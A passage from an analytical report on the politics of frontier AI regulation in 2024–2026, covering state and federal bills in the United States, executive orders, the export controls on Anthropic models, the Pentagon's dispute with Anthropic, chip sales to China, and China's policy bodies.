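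The opponents lost in the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only the largest models. Wiener had left the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the audits out of SB 53, and these were the parts of SB 1047 that would have exposed companies to lawsuits or outside control.

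Signing was also less politically risky for Newsom the second time. An expert group he appointed after the veto had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI asked only that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a federal testing agreement. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups objected again, but this time Newsom signed the bill.

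New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Hinton, Bengio and a group of parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, while Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group Tech:NYC opposed it. Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text close to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

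In May 2026 Illinois passed a third frontier law, which adds compulsory audits. The table compares these measures with the federal draft of June 2026.

| | Duty to avoid unreasonable risk | Published safety plan | Outside audits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours |
| **SB 53** | No | Yes | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
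| **RAISE Act, as signed** | No | Yes | No | Within 72 hours |
| **Illinois** | No | Yes | Yes, by auditors the developer pays | Yes |
| **Federal draft, June 2026** | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors | Yes |

Safety groups have so far got laws passed when the frontier developers would tolerate them, but not when most of the developers fought them. These laws are fairly weak. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

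### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later admitted she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it. So the proposal passed the House partly because few people were paying attention, as Culpepper's theory would predict.

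The budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas opponents can filibuster most other bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. But Senate rules require every provision in a budget bill to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving new federal broadband money. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported it, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the largest technology companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*.

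By then the opposition was large and included many Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in late June. The governors were defending their own power to legislate. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation.

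Cruz tried to split this coalition by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Campaigners argued that companies would use that phrase to challenge the exempted laws, and Blackburn withdrew from the compromise. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then proposed the amendment to strike the moratorium.

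Preemption was less unpopular than the 99 to 1 result suggests, and support for the moratorium may have fallen only a handful of votes short. Democrats had 47 seats and the amendment needed 51 votes, so four Republicans were enough to pass it. Once the moratorium's supporters had clearly lost, they gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

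Catastrophic risk probably had little to do with those votes. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation*, a statement by a group on the losing side, acknowledges that some lawmakers worried about preventing states from protecting minors online. Blackburn seems to have been willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal protections she considered good enough, but Cruz had offered her almost none. Her later bill, whose title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", would place a duty of care on developers, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

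### The defence bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But the defence bill could be filibustered, so the plan needed Democratic votes, and it still offered no federal rules in return. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Republicans were no more united than in July. *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* (Whittaker) describes preemption as the party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were writing their own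 rules. House leaders dropped the idea in early December.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety, which suggests that the White House knew supporters of child-safety laws had defeated it in July.

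An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much a state fears losing money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act if they conflicted with it. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power.

By then Colorado had already weakened its 2024 act, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The change cannot be credited to the task force alone, because Polis had wanted the act changed ever since he signed it and local businesses had lobbied against it for two years. The order did not stop Hochul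 from signing the RAISE Act a week after it was issued, or Illinois from passing its law.

### The Great American AI Act

Unlike earlier proposals, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered something in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Bullock, Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part. Concern about frontier AI thus brought a Democrat into the negotiations, which the tech companies' lobbying had not done.

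The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. CAISI would license independent auditors and could revoke their licences. This addresses a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and so gives them an incentive to hire lenient ones. But Bullock notes that it's unclear what would happen under the federal draft to a developer whose auditor found its precautions inadequate.

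Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but would rather see it fail than pass unchanged. It would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and courts would probably look at a law's effects as well as its wording. Bullock cites a Californian ban on selling certain pork, which the Supreme Court struck down because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be overridden if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

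Sources disagreed even on whether the Illinois law would survive the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would, but according to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed it among the laws that the draft would "federalize". Trahan's office is the better authority on what the sponsors intended.

The draft had opponents on almost every side:

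- The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union joined the safety groups in opposing the override. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the bill a "hard no".
- NetChoice, which represents technology companies, feared that the audits would expose trade secrets.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".
- House Democrats' own commission on AI said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

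Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from adding obligations in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state protections for minors.

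### Why Congress had passed nothing by the midterms

Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, the House passed a bill to make data centres pay the full cost of their new power, according to the Associated Press. The House could therefore act on a complaint about electricity bills, where it was not trying to take anything away from the states.

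The people who controlled the timetable did not want frontier legislation. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" that month, and the speaker, Mike Johnson, thought companies could "self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would get anywhere. Senate negotiators were also discussing a bill that would combine preemption of state laws with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 companies would have had to accept almost nothing in exchange for preemption, but under the terms being discussed they would have to accept a duty of care much like the one they had defeated in California.

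Democrats also had a reason to wait. Ted Lieu, a leader of their commission, said in June that it would have a plan ready by the end of the year for "when Democrats are in control". Suppose a Democrat valued the June draft at 4 out of 10 and a bill written by Democrats at 8. Waiting would be better if the Democratic bill had more than an even chance of becoming law. Lieu's confidence about the election was justified, but a Democratic bill would need more than control of Congress to become law.

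### What the new Congress can do

As of early December 2026, the state laws stand and no federal statute overrides them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. On 4 November, with some races still undecided, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they might have 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. If so, the votes needed would be:

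| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass a bill** | 60 to end a filibuster, so 4 Republicans | 218, so no Republicans |
| **Override a veto** | 67, so 11 Republicans | 290, so 29 Republicans |

Hashim seems optimistic in expecting Congress to pass a bill within months that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and in thinking that Trump might sign it. Democrats could not agree among themselves in June, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Democrats could attach AI rules to a defence bill to make Trump less likely to veto them, but he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly over a dispute about technology companies' legal immunity. Congress overrode that veto with the help of many Republicans, so this route is possible but needs a broad majority.

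Without the president's support, Democrats can still refuse to pass a federal override of state AI laws, hold hearings, and try to deny money to the task force that challenges those laws. They also benefit if Congress does nothing, since state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overturns them.

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* had predicted in April that a Democratic Congress would take this approach. Floor preemption might unite the Democrats, but it would remove most of what the companies hoped to gain. A developer that must already meet California's rules gets little from a federal floor if California can still raise its requirements. The companies would have less reason to ask Trump to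 sign such a law.

### Who can block and who can pass

Opposition from the defenders of state law has been decisive three times: in July 2025, over the defence bill, and over the June draft. They could win these fights without agreeing on what AI policy should be, but to pass a federal law they would have to agree on its contents.

Technology companies have also been better at blocking legislation than at getting it passed. They helped to stop SB 1047 and weaken the RAISE Act, but they failed to get the single federal standard they wanted most, even with Republicans controlling the White House and both chambers of Congress. That failure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Stigler's theory, in which industries get the regulation they want.

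Worry about catastrophic risk united the smaller coalitions behind SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In Washington, however, safety groups were junior partners in an alliance that had other priorities, and they rejected the strongest proposed federal frontier bill largely because of its effect on state laws. Bullock thinks most safety groups would support or at least tolerate an override limited to the state frontier laws, and that child-safety advocates probably would too.

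The original FRONTIER Act comes close to that bargain. It would leave in place state laws on children and on the use of AI, so parents' groups and musicians would have little reason to fight it. Safety groups that still wanted stricter state audits or incident reporting would have to defend them without their most influential allies.

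## United States: the White House, the Pentagon and the chip trade

Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms, but the executive branch held back two companies' models, blacklisted one of those companies as a military supplier and repeatedly changed the rules on selling chips to China. A president can do these things without 60 votes in the Senate, and often without publishing the reasons. Few people have to agree, so access matters more in the White House than in Congress.

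### The cancelled signing

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Fifteen months later, his officials were preparing to review the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public.

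*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May and had already invited leading AI executives. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted more fully in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

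Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes: the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary would be formally consulted. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. On the measure of influence that Dür describes, the distance from their ideal fell from 76 days to 16, so they won 60 of a possible 76 days.

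That score overstates the companies' success, because they didn't stop the scheme. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document. The government still sets the threshold for which models the scheme covers, and the industry still fears compulsion.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before a developer shares its model with "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government, not before a public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long this stage may last. It argues that well-connected firms could use the arrangement to entrench themselves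 while smaller rivals wait. This is close to Stigler's theory. Sam Altman's quick endorsement of the order fits that theory, although OpenAI was complaining about the process before the end of the month.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, which disclaims compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The ban therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said the ban was so broad that it had to disable both models for everyone.

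Anthropic said, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), that officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide but could at first offer Mythos only to American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

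It is hard to say how much safety concerns explain the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not disclosed the order's text. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized officials for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and said they might simply have wanted to crush a company they disliked.

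The treatment of OpenAI offers a partial check. On 17 June Altman sat with Trump at the G7 summit in France. About a week later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identified the offices as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and said that the government had never made such a request before a launch. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. By 8 July OpenAI was cleared to release the model generally.

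OpenAI faced restrictions too, despite its good relations with the president, which suggests they were not only a way of punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that took away products its customers were already using. The difference could be due to timing, or to hostility toward Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been fighting since February.

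OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The company may have had little choice but to comply. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme is voluntary only in name when companies have just seen what happens to a firm that displeases the government. The think tank is a long-standing critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to the lack of published rules and of oversight by courts or Congress.

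*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the August testing framework remained unpublished, but that by October the government had used it to review leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So the United States now has a form of pre-release testing and something close to licensing, but not the predictable procedure that developers want.

### Why the administration moved

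AI models' hacking ability best explains the timing. The administration started planning reviews soon after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and the order directs officials to measure only cyber ability. A model that can break into banks and federal networks also threatens people no president can ignore, so even a president who cared only about a small coalition would have had reason to act.

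Security officials clearly influenced the form of the policy. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, after consulting other agencies. The Treasury comes first among the departments designing the scheme, perhaps because it is responsible for the financial sector's cybersecurity. Whether the security agencies caused the change is less clear, since they had wanted early access to models long before Mythos without obtaining an order like this.

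Voters are a weaker explanation. Navigator found that the priority Americans give AI rose mostly after August, well after the order. In September, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, Trump defended light regulation by pointing to competition from China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The administration therefore intervened when few voters were paying attention and resisted new rules when more of them were. Fear of blame for a disaster may still have mattered in May, but that is different from following the polls.

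Electoral worries are more evident over data centres. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) cites one source who said American officials had planned to avoid the subject at a G20 meeting in September because it had become a contentious midterm issue and Chinese representatives were present.

### Factions in the administration

Officials disagreed about how far possible guardrails should go. By September senior officials had spent months meeting almost daily to discuss them, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The table gives the positions of the main people as reporters and the officials themselves have described them.

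| Person | Role in autumn 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| **Scott Bessent** | Treasury secretary | For some oversight of models; for tighter chip controls |
| **Susie Wiles** | White House chief of staff until November | For some oversight of models |
| **David Sacks** | Outside adviser to Trump | Against a new regulator |
| **Emil Michael** | The Pentagon's technology chief | Wary of slowing development |
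| **Howard Lutnick** | Commerce secretary | Runs export controls and model reviews; resisted tighter chip controls |
| **Sean Cairncross** | National cyber director until November | Warned against overregulation |

Michael's position makes it hard to treat "the security establishment" as a single constituency. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, yet it gained powers from a scheme that Michael, one of the department's leading officials, was suspicious of. Cairncross is equally hard to classify. His office reportedly asked OpenAI to hold back a model in June, but on 1 October he warned against too much regulation (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*).

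Bessent and Wiles's side had more success with case-by-case reviews than with permanent institutions. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen the draft, that the administration had circulated an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, but an executive order alone could not require developers to join a similar body, which might therefore have had little power over those that stayed out.

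In a speech to G20 ministers, Sacks opposed any new regulatory body, arguing that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. The proposal had not moved by early October. Sacks's side has prevailed so far, although the delay may just mean that a divided administration has not made a decision. Meanwhile, the White House was urging other G20 members not to set up AI regulators, which works against stricter international agreements.

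The Commerce Department and the White House science office were also competing. Commerce controls export licences and the testing centre, CAISI. One source, speaking to Curi, dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

In early October Trump gave a "super intelligence" task force 120 days to recommend a policy. One of its co-chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could have unintended consequences, and suggested dividing regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials favour outside audits that report to company boards, because directors who ignored a warning could face trouble under securities law. This might work well for a listed company like Anthropic but less well for OpenAI, which has not yet gone public.

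Kupor planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first, and to stay in close touch with AI companies. Curi does not mention plans to consult unions, child-safety groups or AI safety organisations. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the government's civilian cyber agency was missing from the effort.

### After Wiles

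Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff on 6 November, three days after the midterms (The White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026). Nothing suggests that AI was the reason, but the change mattered for AI because Wiles had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, coordinating the departments involved, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

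Cairncross left later that month. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, took over until the Senate could confirm her. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former official said this could give Clayton more influence and concentrate authority in the White House. An official from the civilian cyber agency instead expected the administration to "cede the narrative back to the companies".

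Either could happen without any change in what companies, voters or generals want, which is a problem for theories that explain policy by outside support alone. If the case for oversight inside the White House depended largely on Wiles, it was less secure than it looked from the list of agencies in the June order. Bessent remains, and the NSA keeps its powers under the order, but someone still has to settle disputes between departments. Miller's views on frontier testing are not yet clear.

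### How far to trust the leaks

Much of this account depends on anonymous officials, who may talk to put public pressure on the president when they are losing an argument or to claim credit when they are winning. The story that Sacks stopped the May signing suits both sides, since it makes him look powerful and gives his opponents someone to blame. Trump himself has confirmed only that he was worried about America's lead.

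Sources can also disagree about simple facts. One told Curi that Elon Musk would have attended the September G20 meeting in person if officials had coordinated better, while another said Musk's team had consistently preferred video.

Some claims have better support. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but only a single unnamed source has said which offices asked. The two texts of the June order show what changed between May and June, but not who was responsible. Leaks are probably most reliable about which options officials were considering, since several people can see a draft, and least reliable about whose argument persuaded the president, who may have heard it in a private phone call.

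### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon both made their demands public in their dispute over military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic won a military contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without human control, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with personal data. Defence officials would accept no restrictions beyond those in law, arguing that a private company should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may do.

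In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using powers that Congress had intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, because its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The label was a bigger threat, because it could force defence contractors to remove Claude from their military work, and cautious customers might drop the company altogether.

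OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day later, the Center for American Progress notes. This weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use worse models. Because OpenAI was willing to sign, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing and lose much less by it. Developers face a similar problem when they consider slowing down alone.

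Anthropic sued, and the courts ruled differently on two designations that the Pentagon had made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

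The two findings can both be true, because officials can act out of anger at a company that also poses some real risk. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer that updates its models has some ability to influence them. A company could reassure the Pentagon by giving up that ability, but it would also lose the ability to shut its models off remotely.

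So far the Pentagon has determined the terms of military AI. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 extended its position to national security agencies, and Anthropic resisted but did not win the two limits it sought. Still, the NSA was trying out Mythos while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and investors bought the company's shares in November. A supplier whose model is hard to replace can apparently refuse the military and survive. A smaller company, or one with an ordinary product, would be taking a much greater risk.

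### Nvidia and China in 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more success with the White House than Amodei, but Nvidia did not always get its way.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules | Loss |
| May 2025 | Cancellation of Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports worldwide | Gain |
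| July to August 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Gain |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the more powerful H200, in return for 25 per cent | Gain |
| November 2026 | Restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Loss |

Nvidia's lobbying and Chinese pressure both gave the administration reason to allow H20 sales again, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. Huang met Trump in July 2025, days before Nvidia announced that it could resume sales. But Huang had also attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in April, shortly before the administration imposed the licence requirement, so access alone did not guarantee success. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Lutnick said that the H20 decision was part of a trade deal to get them back.

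Nvidia also argued that selling American chips to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would create a market for Chinese competitors. This appealed to Trump's advisers. Opponents argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so selling it to them gives away an advantage. Chip sales also matter for catastrophic risk, because American developers could spend longer on testing if they had a bigger lead, and a government that gives up control of chips loses one of the few ways to enforce a limit on training.

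Many members of Congress from both parties sided with security. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access to advanced chips. The same month, its foreign affairs committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block some chip sales to China. Both majorities were much larger than any frontier safety bill has had in Washington. But the president can grant export licences without asking Congress, and legislators would have needed a new law to stop him. Nvidia had access to the president and prevailed over them on the H200.

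### The November rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reported that the administration issued a rule to close this loophole in November 2026. Trump had earlier told Lutnick to pursue restrictions, but Lutnick resisted, arguing that they would start a trade war. Bessent publicly criticised the delay and complained that "Commerce has the pen".

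The Commerce Department published the rule, but according to its text, officials wrote it "by and at" the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, thought this unusual wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming". The wording is much better evidence of a split than an anonymous briefing, because the departments put it in a legal document.

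The quarrel doesn't fit the simplest version of Allison's theory. Lutnick favoured chip exports, as the theory would predict of a commerce secretary, but in June his department stopped Anthropic serving foreigners. A treasury isn't an obvious opponent of trade with China either. Personal rivalry may be part of the explanation, since Lutnick and Bessent had competed for the Treasury job before Trump took office. The two cases also differed in their consequences abroad, since taking a model away from Anthropic carried little risk of Chinese retaliation.

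Within hours of the White House's instruction, Trump said he understood "both sides" and would make a decision. He was about to leave for Asia and worried about insulting China. Waldvogel and colleagues quote Kyle Chan of Brookings, who doubted Beijing would react strongly and thought the more influential officials there wanted to stop relying on Nvidia anyway. If Chan is right, Trump's caution gave China something that many of its leaders valued less than he assumed.

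The security side won the rule while Nvidia was politically weak. Huang, the company's executive with the best access to Trump, had just resigned over a scandal that included a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Bessent wanted the next chief executive to come from outside the company, but Trump suggested bringing Huang back. Nvidia did so on 23 November, and Trump claimed the credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

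The administration has also not settled on a replacement for Biden's diffusion rule. It had promised one (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*), and officials were still debating it in September 2026. Enforcement may matter more than the rule's wording. On 3 December, Huang told senators that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The Commerce Department, whose secretary had resisted the new restrictions, is mainly responsible for stopping the smuggling.

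## China: the party leadership, ministries and companies

Officials in Beijing leak far less than those in Washington, and China has no lobbying records or contested national elections. Analysts therefore infer who has influence from appointments, the names on a regulation, changes in wording between its draft and final text, and who joins delegations abroad.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the order in which ministries sign a regulation is one measure of their standing and affects their budgets and their officials' careers. But a ministry can sign second without having changed the text. Sheehan warns in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that turf wars are very hard to understand from outside, and calls parts of the analysis "(informed) speculation". Sheehan and a few colleagues produced much of the English-language research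 on Chinese AI policy, so agreement between their studies is not independent confirmation.

### How China's leader stays in power

The Communist Party has about 100 million members. Every five years some 2,300 delegates meet at a congress to elect the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members. The committee then elects the Politburo, its seven-member Standing Committee and the general secretary. In practice the committee approves a list that the top leaders settled beforehand. Xi Jinping became general secretary in 2012 and began a third term in 2022. The next congress is due in autumn 2027.

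The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993) that the Central Committee's vote nevertheless matters. The top leaders appoint the ministers, generals and provincial chiefs who sit on the committee, and the committee has the formal power to choose the top leaders. Shirk called this "reciprocal accountability", because each side can end the other's career. In practice, the power to choose leaders lay with a few hundred people, including retired elders and military commanders. Provincial officials were the largest bloc on the committee. Shirk thought this helped to explain why Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms gave the provinces so much money and discretion.

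Other scholars doubt that any fixed group chooses the leader. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) argues that personal prestige, compromising information and control of the armed forces decided past power struggles, and that votes mostly ratified the result. In 1989, for instance, Deng and other elders removed the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, although none of them sat on the Standing Committee. So Xi's winning coalition might be a majority of the Central Committee (about 100 people), a majority of the Standing Committee (four people), or whoever commands the troops and bodyguards in Beijing.

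Xi's purges have made the first of these less plausible. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior generals, including a Politburo member. Only 168 full members attended that month's meeting of the Central Committee, which has 205 at full strength. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's highest-ranking general.

Purges can weaken a large body much more than a small one. Suppose that *k* people must agree in secret to remove a leader, and that each has a probability *r* of informing on the others. The chance that nobody informs is

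(1 − r)^k

If r is 2 per cent, four members of the Standing Committee would keep the secret 92 per cent of the time, but 103 members of the Central Committee would keep it only 12 per cent of the time. If fear raises r to 5 per cent, the chances fall to 81 per cent and 0.5 per cent. These values of r are invented, but they show how Xi could escape accountability to the Central Committee without changing its rules. Shirk's later book, *Overreach* (2022), describes officials who compete to prove their loyalty by overdoing whatever they think Xi wants.

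The purges could also mean that Xi fears the people around him, since a leader who felt safe would have less need to purge anyone. Either way, he probably needs the support of only a small group, so under selectorate theory its members have good reason to act on dangers they believe could destroy them. Their beliefs about AI depend on which ministries reach them.

### What each body wants

| Body | Main interest in AI | Measures it supports |
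|---|---|---|
| **Cyberspace Administration (CAC)** | Control of online content | Testing before release; registration, which resembles licensing |
| **National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)** | Growth, investment and computing capacity | Signs the CAC's rules; few of its own |
| **Industry ministry** | Use of AI in industry | Testing, through technical standards |
| **Science ministry** | Research and dependence on foreign technology | Ethics reviews; otherwise quiet |
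| **Foreign ministry** | China's standing and a central role for the UN | International agreements |
| **Public security ministry** | Cybercrime and network security | Security rules for networks |
| **State security ministry** | Espionage and foreign intelligence | Testing for cyber weaknesses |
| **Army** | Military use of commercial advances | Quiet in public |

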